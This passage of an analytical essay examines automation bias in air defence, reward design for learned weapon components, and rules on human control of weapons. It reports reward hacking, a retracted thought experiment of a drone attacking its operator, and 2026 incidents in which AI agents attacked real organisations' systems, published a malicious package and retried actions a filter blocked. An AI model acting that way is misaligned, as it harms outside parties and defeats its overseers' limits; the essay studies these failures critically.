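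*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot adviser with a human one, which Holbrook and colleagues had not done. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of cadets with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer. When the assistant then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again.

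A moral dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure error. Every cadet also received advice, so some might have changed their minds only because the experimenters asked again. Still, the near-identical figures suggest that much of what is called automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser. The officers aboard USS *Vincennes* deferred in the same way to their colleagues' shouted reports.

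Two smaller military experiments varied how reliable the machine was. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested seventeen military aviators on several simultaneous tasks, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. How much the aviators said they trusted automation did not predict how much they used it. They followed its prompts more when their workload was higher. With seventeen people, the experiment could have detected only a strong link between trust and use, but the result is consistent with that of the airline pilots, whose response to engine fires differed from what they had said about them.

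In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve soldiers with a rifle-mounted identification device had to fire at threats and spare friendly targets under time pressure. Neither the device's reliability nor the visibility significantly affected how many threats they missed. Twelve people are too few to rule out an effect that would matter in battle.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

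Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested several remedies at once on 144 students, using the simulator from the earlier experiment. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer. The experimenters told one group that they could check the instructions and another that they must. A third group also had to check, and learned about the two kinds of error people make with automation and how to avoid them.

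Only this last kind of training clearly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must check. Adding a second person or the word "Verify" made no difference. None of the measures reduced the number of events that people missed when the computer was silent.

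This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a second operator will catch the first one's mistakes. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, which may have kept them from watching properly, but the second person in a Patriot shelter has other work too. The training reduced the kind of error that is dangerous in semi-automatic mode but not the kind that is dangerous in automatic mode, which matters when choosing between the two.

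Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. An order that assigns responsibility to an operator may therefore determine who is blamed without making the operator more careful.

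People who are told how reliable each source is can choose well between them, at least under easy conditions. Skitka asked seventy students to imagine an airliner whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. She told them how reliable each source was and varied this over eighteen choices. The students mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong prompts because they never look at the other evidence, rather than because they see it and dismiss it. If she is right, designers should put the contrary evidence beside the advice. But her students had no time pressure and no other tasks, so the experiment is only a first step towards showing that this works in battle.

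Explanations have worked less well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs make people check the machine's output themselves, and that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Research described in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* measured trust, which is not a benefit in itself if the robot is wrong. It found that more openness about what a robot was doing raised people's trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

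Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, which reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in their own study had already given an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Answering first helps only if people have some evidence to base their answer on.

Switching the machine off may not undo its influence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. A crew that switches to manual identification after an hour of bad labels might likewise keep making the same errors.

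### Rejecting good advice

After seeing a machine fail once, people can trust it less than they should. In research that the U.S. Army describes, people who saw a robot make a mistake rated it as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes, and their ratings recovered only slowly. If crews react the same way, one false track early in a deployment could make them hesitate over a real missile weeks later. However, the experiment measured opinions, and the aviators' behaviour shows that people's opinions of a machine are a poor predictor of how they use it.

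Kahn and colleagues concluded that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that training had not helped. Their counts don't support this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. They counted 516, so they seem to have included every such round, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. This probably explains why the figures for both groups are close to half.

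The counting problem does not undermine the finding about wrong advice and, if anything, makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. They were better at the task, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often, and they still followed it less.

The same paper gives *Vincennes* as its example of distrust, but the officers overlooked Aegis's altitude reading rather than rejecting it, much as Skitka's students overlooked their gauges. The paper also states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but Aegis could not tell types of aircraft apart.

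### From the laboratory to a live battery

West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and Skitka's students 65% of the time, while virtually all the airline pilots shut down an engine on a false alert. The cadets' figure includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a mistake they had already made, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. But much of the variation probably reflects what people could see, how busy they were and what they believed about the adviser, so no single rate of automation bias can be applied to combat.

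Many participants also had little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who knew and cared little about the tasks. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like their own work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey's subtotals don't quite add up, but the pattern is plausible. The airline pilots are an important exception, since they were experts in a realistic cockpit.

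Kahn argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that armed forces could do better than civilian users of AI because they control how their people train, test equipment and follow procedures. But the US Army had that control before 2003 and used it to teach crews to trust Patriot. The experiments mostly test one person at a time. They leave out rank, which can make a junior operator reluctant to contradict an officer, and the fear of being hit by the missile on the screen.

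The hardest condition to reproduce is how rarely real systems fail. Skitka's computer failed at 12 events in 100, and Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong half the time. If a weapon mislabels one track in 10,000, observing people's responses to 100 failures would take a million tracks, or more than 5,500 hours of testing at twenty seconds per track. Experimenters therefore make failures common, which gives participants more reason to stay alert than a crew has in the field. The laboratory results are probably too optimistic, at least about vigilance.

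## Whether a trained system can pursue what its operators did not ask for

The computers in those experiments gave wrong advice because the experimenters had programmed them to, and Patriot mislabelled the RAF Tornado because programmers had written criteria that were too broad. In both cases somebody could find and read the faulty rule. Newer air defence systems contain parts whose behaviour nobody specified in written rules. Engineers train these parts on examples or rewards, then test what they have learned.

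### What training changes

Engineers mostly use two methods to train systems. In supervised learning, they supply labelled examples, such as pictures marked "drone" or "bird", and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. In reinforcement learning, the program acts by trial and error, usually in a simulation, and receives a score called a reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely.

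A program can score well without doing what its designers intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things under tables. They also collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, a program sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. They chose cases that were surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

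*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates flaws that a model exploits during training from flaws that it exploits in use. A bad reward shapes the system's behaviour before deployment, and a badly worded task can bring out unintended behaviour later. The first problem matters most for a weapon trained to maximise a score, and the second for an AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language.

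Written rules can also defeat their own purpose, as when a Phalanx gun apparently treated a falling wreck as a new target. But an engineer can read Patriot's point values and work out that a lost pilot with a dead transponder may be scored as hostile. With a trained network, the engineer usually has to test that case to find the fault, so it stays hidden if nobody thinks of the test.

### Which air defence systems use learned parts

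Manufacturers use the term "AI" loosely. Lockheed Martin (2025) states that every PAC-3 missile fielded has had an "embedded AI software component", which would include the two fired at Nathan White's jet in 2003. The company does not explain what the component does or whether it was trained on data, and it says it is still investing in machine learning for the PAC-3. Programmers have long used "AI" for rules written by hand, so the statement is no reason to attribute White's death to a trained system.

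Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) reports that specialists ashore process data that Aegis ships record on missions and use it to update files of weights. One such update helps the radar tell real threats from other tracks. This work used to take weeks and now takes hours. The company wants to do it aboard the ships so that Aegis could learn almost in real time.

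This is a manufacturer advertising its product, and *Aegis Modernization Program*, the report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E) for the 2025 fiscal year, does not mention machine learning. Both accounts may be right, since the learned part could be small or recent. It is more worrying that the weights could change many times before the testers finish their reports. They had too little data to judge how effective several current versions of Aegis are, and expected to finish in 2027 and 2028.

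Lockheed Martin says it leaves the certified software underneath unchanged and automates the testing of updates. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who manages the Navy's shipboard combat systems, also credited automated testing with speeding up software changes during the war with Iran (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). Automated tests are good at checking that an update has not broken something that worked before, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake that nobody has thought of.

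Another learned component would come closer to judging intent. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reported that two American warships were due in 2026 to receive a prototype that picks possible targets out of sensor data and predicts what they will do next.

Counter-drone weapons already rely on AI for more of the engagement. Merops is a small interceptor drone launched from a truck. Hepburn (2026), in *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank*, writes that American, Polish and Romanian forces have it and that the United States sent thousands to the Middle East. Merops can identify drones and close in on them, and it uses AI to navigate when an enemy jams its signals, according to UAS Vision's *NATO Deploys AI-Powered Merops System to Counter Russian Drone Threats*. Unmanned Airspace's *Romania strengthens air defence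 with Merops C-UAS and SHORAD-VSHORAD systems* also describes AI algorithms for detection and tracking. The US military has also ordered Bumblebee V2, whose software lets it "identify, track, and collide with other drones", according to an Army officer quoted in Scher's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality* (2026). None of these accounts explains how the software was made, but engineers now almost always use training to build software that recognises objects in video.

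*Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a clearer division of labour, in which the operator selects a target and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies the enemy drone, tracks it and hits it by itself. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* reports that MaXon Systems developed the technology and that it automates 95% of the process. The remaining 5% includes the decision to attack.

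The operator's decision may not determine what the interceptor hits. The operator authorises an attack on a track, but ground radar typically guides the interceptor only to within a few hundred metres of its target. A camera guides it the rest of the way, and software identifies which object in view is the track. If a friendly aircraft is nearby, the software could pick the wrong object, as Hawley believes the PAC-3's seeker did with White's jet.

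Accounts differ on whether Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret, needs a person's permission to fire. In *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, Kabachynskyi writes that it tells birds from drones, aims and fires "all on its own", and that a prototype had shot down four Shahed attack drones. DroneXL (2025) reports that a person must still authorise firing. Both could be right if "on its own" means only that no soldier has to aim the gun, which is how Kabachynskyi first explains the phrase. The turret would then be operating semi-automatically, aiming itself but firing only when a person authorises it.

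The US Army chose Anduril, a defence technology company, to develop its counter-drone fire control, according to *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that Anduril's Lattice software links detection, tracking, classification and engagement, but neither announcement identifies which of these functions, if any, are learned from data.

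In public accounts of fielded systems, trained components mainly recognise objects and steer towards them. Permission to fire still comes from a person or from settings that a person entered. Researchers have also trained programs to choose the targets.

### A reward that makes friendly fire worthwhile

A hypothetical system learns when to fire from a score. It gains 10 points for each enemy aircraft it destroys and loses 1 for each missile it launches. There is no added penalty for hitting a friendly aircraft. We assume for simplicity that every missile hits.

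If *p* is the chance that a track is hostile, firing earns 10*p* − 1 points on average and holding fire earns none. Firing therefore scores better whenever *p* is above 0.1, and successful training will push the system towards firing at any track more than 10% likely to be hostile. Suppose it meets ten tracks, each 20% likely to be hostile. If it fires at all of them, it loses 10 points for firing and, on average, gains 20 for destroying two enemies. On average it also destroys eight friends, which doesn't change its score, so it finishes an average of 10 points ahead of a system that held fire.

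The unwanted shots follow directly from the score, even though nobody wrote "fire at 10%" and a reviewer might not notice that the score implies it. They happen because the designers left something they cared about out of the score, not because the system is hostile to friendly pilots or has a hidden aim.

If the score also subtracts 1,000 points for each friendly aircraft the system shoots down, firing is worth 10*p* − 1 − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 1,001 ÷ 1,010, or about 99.1%. This protects friendly pilots, but the system will now let through a track that is 98% likely to be an enemy missile, because the score still ignores what that missile would destroy. Subtracting *L* points for each enemy missile that gets through would lower the threshold to 1,001 ÷ (1,010 + *L*).

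| What the score counts | Fires when a track is more likely to be hostile than |
|---|---|
| 10 per enemy destroyed, −1 per missile | 10% |
| The same, and −1,000 per friendly loss | 99.1% |
| The same, and −1,000 per enemy that gets through | 49.8% |
| The same, but −10,000 per enemy that gets through | 9.1% |

In the last row, the threshold returns to about where it started, this time because somebody decided that missing a missile is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That may be reasonable for a city facing ballistic missiles. But a commander should make that judgement, and in a trained system an engineer may make it months earlier by choosing a number.

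Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a program to assign four weapons to a swarm of 50 attacking drones. The reward did not include friendly losses. It was zero until a drone hit a protected zone, and then negative in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. The trained program consistently allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule.

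Every drone in Palmas's simulation was hostile, and at each step the program had to pick a drone for each weapon and could not hold fire. These simplifications are sensible for studying a mass attack, and Palmas presents the program as an aid that ranks threats for a human operator or another controller. But a penalty of 1,000 for friendly losses would have changed nothing, because no friendly aircraft ever appeared in the simulation. Such a penalty works only if the training includes friendly aircraft that the program could hit and gives it some way to recognise them.

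Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) illustrate the second condition in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They trained a neural network to fly a small interceptor at a drone, first in simulation and then in real flights, where it intercepted manoeuvring targets. At each moment the network receives 38 numbers describing the target's position and movement, the quality of the camera's fix on it, and the interceptor's own flight. None of them indicates whose aircraft the target is. A separate program finds the target in the camera image and gives a confidence score for whether it is a drone, but does not distinguish hostile drones from others. In the test flights, the interceptor and target had the same type of airframe. Because the network cannot identify whose aircraft it is intercepting, whoever launches such an interceptor has to get the identification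 right.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues did anticipate another way the network could score well without hitting the target. It earned points for closing on the target and keeping it in the centre of the picture, so it might have learned to linger nearby and collect points. They therefore added a bonus for interception that shrinks over time. Without this bonus, observers might have seen the drone follow its target and apparently refuse to attack, when the cause would have been a term missing from the scoring formula.

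### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a weapon turning on its controllers came from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The Society's report, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covered a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. According to the report, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, a drone in a simulated test had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. According to a passage quoted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone began destroying the communication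 tower instead.

The events Hamilton described never happened, so the story is not evidence of what any drone has done. The Air Force denied running any such test, and the Society announced that Hamilton had retracted his comments and described the simulation as a hypothetical "thought experiment", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* also reports that he "misspoke".

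The thought experiment is coherent, but it depends on a design mistake: awarding points for strikes the operator has not approved. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys scores 70, while one that silences the operator and destroys all ten scores 100. If the designers award points only for approved strikes, silencing the operator cuts the score from 70 to zero. Destroying the communications tower also helps the drone only if it may fire without a reply, which is the default in automatic mode. A drone that physically could not release a weapon without approval would gain nothing from cutting the link.

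The drone would also have to discover the tactic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would have to attack the operator by chance in the simulation, probably many times, before the algorithm could reinforce the behaviour. It could not learn this in a simulation that had no operator to attack. General-purpose AI agents, by contrast, already have broad knowledge and can use it to work out a new approach without having practised it.

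### AI agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

The AI company Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had given each model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth and was more critical of the models' conduct.

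In July the company had thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning tended to favour whatever let them continue. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Researchers reran that case from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

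Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one. The model went ahead far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

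Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased and that they were reckless, meaning they were willing to cause harm in narrow pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done. The company was judging its own products, though it published the most damaging transcript and gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to investigate independently.

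The incidents show that a capable agent can treat a limit as something to get around. The model that published the package tried to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address, and when that failed, it found a free email service. In later experiments, when a filter blocked the same model's dangerous actions, the model often tried slightly altered versions of them. The prompts had never stated which systems were off limits, so the instructions were partly at fault.

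These findings do not transfer directly to fire control. The agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours and could write programs, open accounts and search the internet. Van Hamersveld's network controls a throttle and three control surfaces, and Palmas's program picks drones from a list. Neither can change its orders or approach its operator. The security tests also asked the models to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products. In a simulated reconstruction, the model from the worst case took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer ones about 30%. These rates come from a computer-hacking exercise designed to provoke the behaviour, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an air defence system would fire on friendly forces.

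The separation between the two kinds of system may not last. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model, the type of AI behind these agents, to assign interceptors to incoming threats. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites reports that the US military used the general-purpose model Claude within its Maven targeting software during the war with Iran. Helping to choose ground targets is different from firing a Patriot. Air defence would resemble the security incidents much more closely if an armed force let such a model send messages, change a battery's settings and release its missiles.

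One possible cause of the incidents does apply to simpler systems. Anthropic suggests that its models may be too ready to conclude that they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Palmas's program was trained in an environment where everything in the sky was an enemy. A system can learn to rely on an assumption that was always true in training, and the training would not have penalised it for doing so, even if the assumption is dangerous elsewhere.

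### Whether any of this is initiative

A soldier who is ordered to cross a river and finds a boat when the bridge is down shows initiative, even though the commander set the aim. The agents showed initiative in the same sense. They chose steps that nobody had suggested, including some their makers would have forbidden, and looked for another way when one failed. This still counts as initiative even though the behaviour came from training, because a soldier's habits also come from training.

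The objection to the word "initiative" is that it suggests the machine has an aim of its own, and Anthropic found none. No designer or operator had set the model the goal of publishing a malicious package, but the model pursued it as a step towards the secret it had been told to find. The word fits the imaginary system that shoots friends for points even less, since that system does exactly what its score rewards. Calling this the machine's initiative also draws attention away from whoever chose the score. RUSI similarly argues that commanders and analysts must answer for a mistaken strike even if no human explicitly decided to hit the target.

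It is fair to say that the agents found their own ways to pursue their goals, but there is no sign that they chose the goals themselves. The learned components described in air defence so far have very little choice even of methods, because their designers give them so few possible actions. If one of them leads to a friendly loss, investigators should look first at what it was rewarded for, which examples it trained on and whether it had any way to recognise friendly forces.

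If a system kept working towards some result after its operators had withdrawn the task, or gave up reward to reach it, that would be evidence that it had an aim of its own. Experimenters can test for both behaviours, but a system that showed neither might still have such an aim. Even with the models' written reasoning and some measurements of their internal workings, Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

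## Rules on human control of weapons that select targets

A government can decide who must choose a weapon's targets without settling whether machines have aims. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the people who design, buy, test and use American weapons. One of its purposes is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. Because it is a policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

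The 2023 version still seems to be in force. As late as July, Tan (2026) called for an update to its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But the pressure to move faster is growing. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) described a November memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth aims to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons.

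### What the directive counts as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that does this while someone watches and can stop it is still autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects each target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type of aircraft does not count as a specific group.

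Applied to weapons described earlier, the definitions work out as follows.

| Weapon and mode | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The operator who presses ENGAGE | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot, automatic | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Phalanx, automatic | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Interceptor drone sent after a target that an operator picked | The operator | Semi-autonomous |

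In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may still find, track, identify and rank the targets, choose the moment to fire and guide the missile. The category therefore depends on who selects the target, regardless of where the information used to select it comes from. If the crew that shot down the RAF Tornado was operating in semi-automatic mode, as the evidence suggests, the weapon was semi-autonomous that night, even though the crew had little information beyond a label from the machine.

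Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. The 2003 launch that killed Nathan White shows how such procedures can fail. In Hawley's account, the selected target did not exist, so the seeker found White's jet instead.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

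The directive chiefly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, an American disarmament group, noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it had been central to the American position at the United Nations.

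The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, although the phrase is often taken to mean that. A commander who decides in the morning that a battery may fire automatically on ballistic missiles has exercised judgement over the use of force, but the word "appropriate" leaves open whether that was enough judgement.

Some vagueness is justified, because the directive covers both guns that have five seconds to stop a missile and weapons that could search for targets for hours. A single fixed rule would be impossible for the guns to meet or far too loose for the searching weapons. But the vagueness also means that nobody can say when a unit has fallen below the standard. On the day before White died, an officer could have defended the standby rule for Patriot launchers as "appropriate", and a critic could have used the same word to attack it. The Pentagon could keep the flexibility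 and still list what a commander must weigh, such as the time available and the number of friendly aircraft nearby.

### Testing, displays and unintended engagements

Under the more specific requirements, testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They need enough evidence to be confident that the weapon will complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or prompt the operator for more input.

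Software changes made after the main operational tests trigger further testing to check that critical safety features still work. Programmes must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. For systems that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Quick reprogramming helps when a fault appears, but it also makes frequent changes easier, and the Pentagon's testing office was already years from finishing its reports on current versions of Aegis.

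Displays must make clear "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". They must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and review their training so that crews and commanders understand the system's limitations. In 2003 the Army would have failed this last requirement, because it knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft and did not tell the crews.

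The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes both attacks on the wrong target and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The causes of failure it recognises include coding errors, jamming, human error and situations that nobody anticipated. The directive therefore covers a case in which a crew follows its display and shoots down an ally, even if every part of the weapon worked.

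The directive sets no numerical limit on the risk of unintended engagements. Officials must reduce that risk to "acceptable levels", which, under the directive's definition, does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A threshold for the weapon alone would not be enough, because even with a low error rate, a large share of alarms can be false when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, as it was over Iraq in 2003.

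### The exemption for supervised defence

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces receive them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in an urgent military need. Some weapons don't need it at all, and the most important exemption for air defence covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
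- It attacks "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
- It is for local defence of a manned installation, or of ships and vehicles with people aboard.
- It is there to intercept attacks that come too fast or in too great a number.

Phalanx easily fits this description, as do Aegis and Patriot when defending a ship or base in their automatic modes. A crewed jet is probably materiel too, because the word refers to military equipment in general, so the condition does little to protect its pilot.

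The exemption removes only the senior review. The rules on human judgement, testing, displays, training and legal review still apply. Decades of use also give officials more evidence about these weapons than they have about a new kind of attack drone.

But a modified version of an existing system is also exempt from the senior review as long as its intended use stays within the exemption. If engineers added a machine-learned component to Aegis that chose targets for the defence of a ship, the three officials would not have to review it, although their review is meant to examine this kind of new technology. A sensible amendment would keep the exemption for existing designs but end it when learned software takes over selecting targets.

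### Bode and Watts on meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons usually ask for a stronger standard than appropriate judgement. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for a proposed legal and ethical standard of how much people must understand and decide when force is used. Its supporters want operators to do more than press a button because a computer prompted them to.

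In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argued that air defence systems had been eroding this standard for decades while diplomats discussed future weapons. They drew on their catalogue of 28 systems and on failures involving four of them: Aegis, Patriot, the Tor that hit Flight 752, and the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Bode and Watts argue that as aircraft and missiles became faster, designers handed more of the work to machines, usually through a series of modest-looking upgrades. Operators went from running engagements to watching them. Their remaining job was small but very hard, because they had to spot a rare error in seconds with little awareness of the situation. Armed forces went on using the weapons, other states bought them, and few people objected. In this way, they think, a minimal human role came to seem normal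 without anyone openly deciding that it should. Negotiators now writing a standard for human control may put that low level of control into law.

In 2014, for example, Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told the British Parliament in writing that a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations. He made an exception for how a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, acquire their targets, but said that a human had to authorise the release there too. When a Phalanx is in automatic mode, the only authorisation is the decision to switch it on. Calling that decision human authorisation of every release uses the phrase very loosely.

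Bode and Watts propose three conditions for people who use weapons that select targets. Operators should understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output instead of simply trusting it. Bode and Watts want international law to require these conditions, along with the ability to abort an attack. They consider training necessary but warn that it won't solve everything.

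These conditions are much more useful than the word "meaningful" alone because an inspector could check them. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did not know about the software's weakness and had no wider air picture, so the first two conditions were not met even before the jet appeared.

The historical claim is harder to prove because much of the catalogue rests on public material, including manufacturers' advertising. Bode and Watts acknowledge that a weapon may have automatic functions that its crews don't use, so a six-second reaction time is evidence of what the weapon can do but doesn't establish how often crews use that capability.

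The incidents Bode and Watts cite also only partly support their argument. Captain Rogers had more than three minutes to decide aboard *Vincennes*, and the operator near Tehran broke his orders by firing, so neither launch shows a machine too fast for human judgement. Bode and Watts reply that investigators blame "human error" too readily and overlook what complicated systems ask of people. This fairly describes the displays on *Vincennes*, but it is an argument about bad design and would apply even if the machine had taken over no decisions.

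Militaries have both increased and reduced the human role, often after an accident. Patriot's automatic mode went from forbidden to standard, but after the 2003 shootdowns the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. Bode and Watts do show that states rarely present these choices to the people negotiating rules.

### Speed, and targets that are mostly missiles

Supporters of supervised defence answer that the job can't be done more slowly. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, argued in 2019 that modern speeds and reaction times left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. Hawley, who opposes careless automation, agrees that people cannot direct ballistic missile engagements step by step. Bode and Watts liken this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the stated need for faster reactions creates the push towards artificial intelligence.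 Their point doesn't help a captain with a missile a mile away, though it may be true of how armed forces choose their weapons over decades.

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and the Israeli system Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they "target munitions rather than people", work within tight limits and allow a human override. An incoming missile has no crew, and it may kill many people if it isn't destroyed.

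This is a strong argument for allowing the weapons, but it gives little reason to be less careful with them, because it covers only their intended targets and all the friendly-fire deaths came from hitting something else. Patriot was being used against ballistic missiles when it killed White. The range of intended targets is also widening. Bode and Watts note that Phalanx and similar guns can now engage small boats, and they quote Russia's state arms export agency, which markets a naval gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against enemy troops on shore.

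Nobody can approve each shot in the last few seconds of a missile attack, but people have minutes or hours to decide whether a gun should be in automatic mode all week, or whether a battery with no missiles in its sky should keep standing permission to fire. The need for speed therefore justifies less than supporters of automatic fire sometimes claim. A rule on human control could allow automatic fire against missiles and still limit when crews switch it on, for how long, and with which friendly forces in range.

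### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the conference instead gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding.

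*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, it said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on talk in the corridors, but Jurist describes the same outcome.

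The main positions at the conference were these.

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions in a treaty |
| Russia | Existing law of war already covers these weapons |
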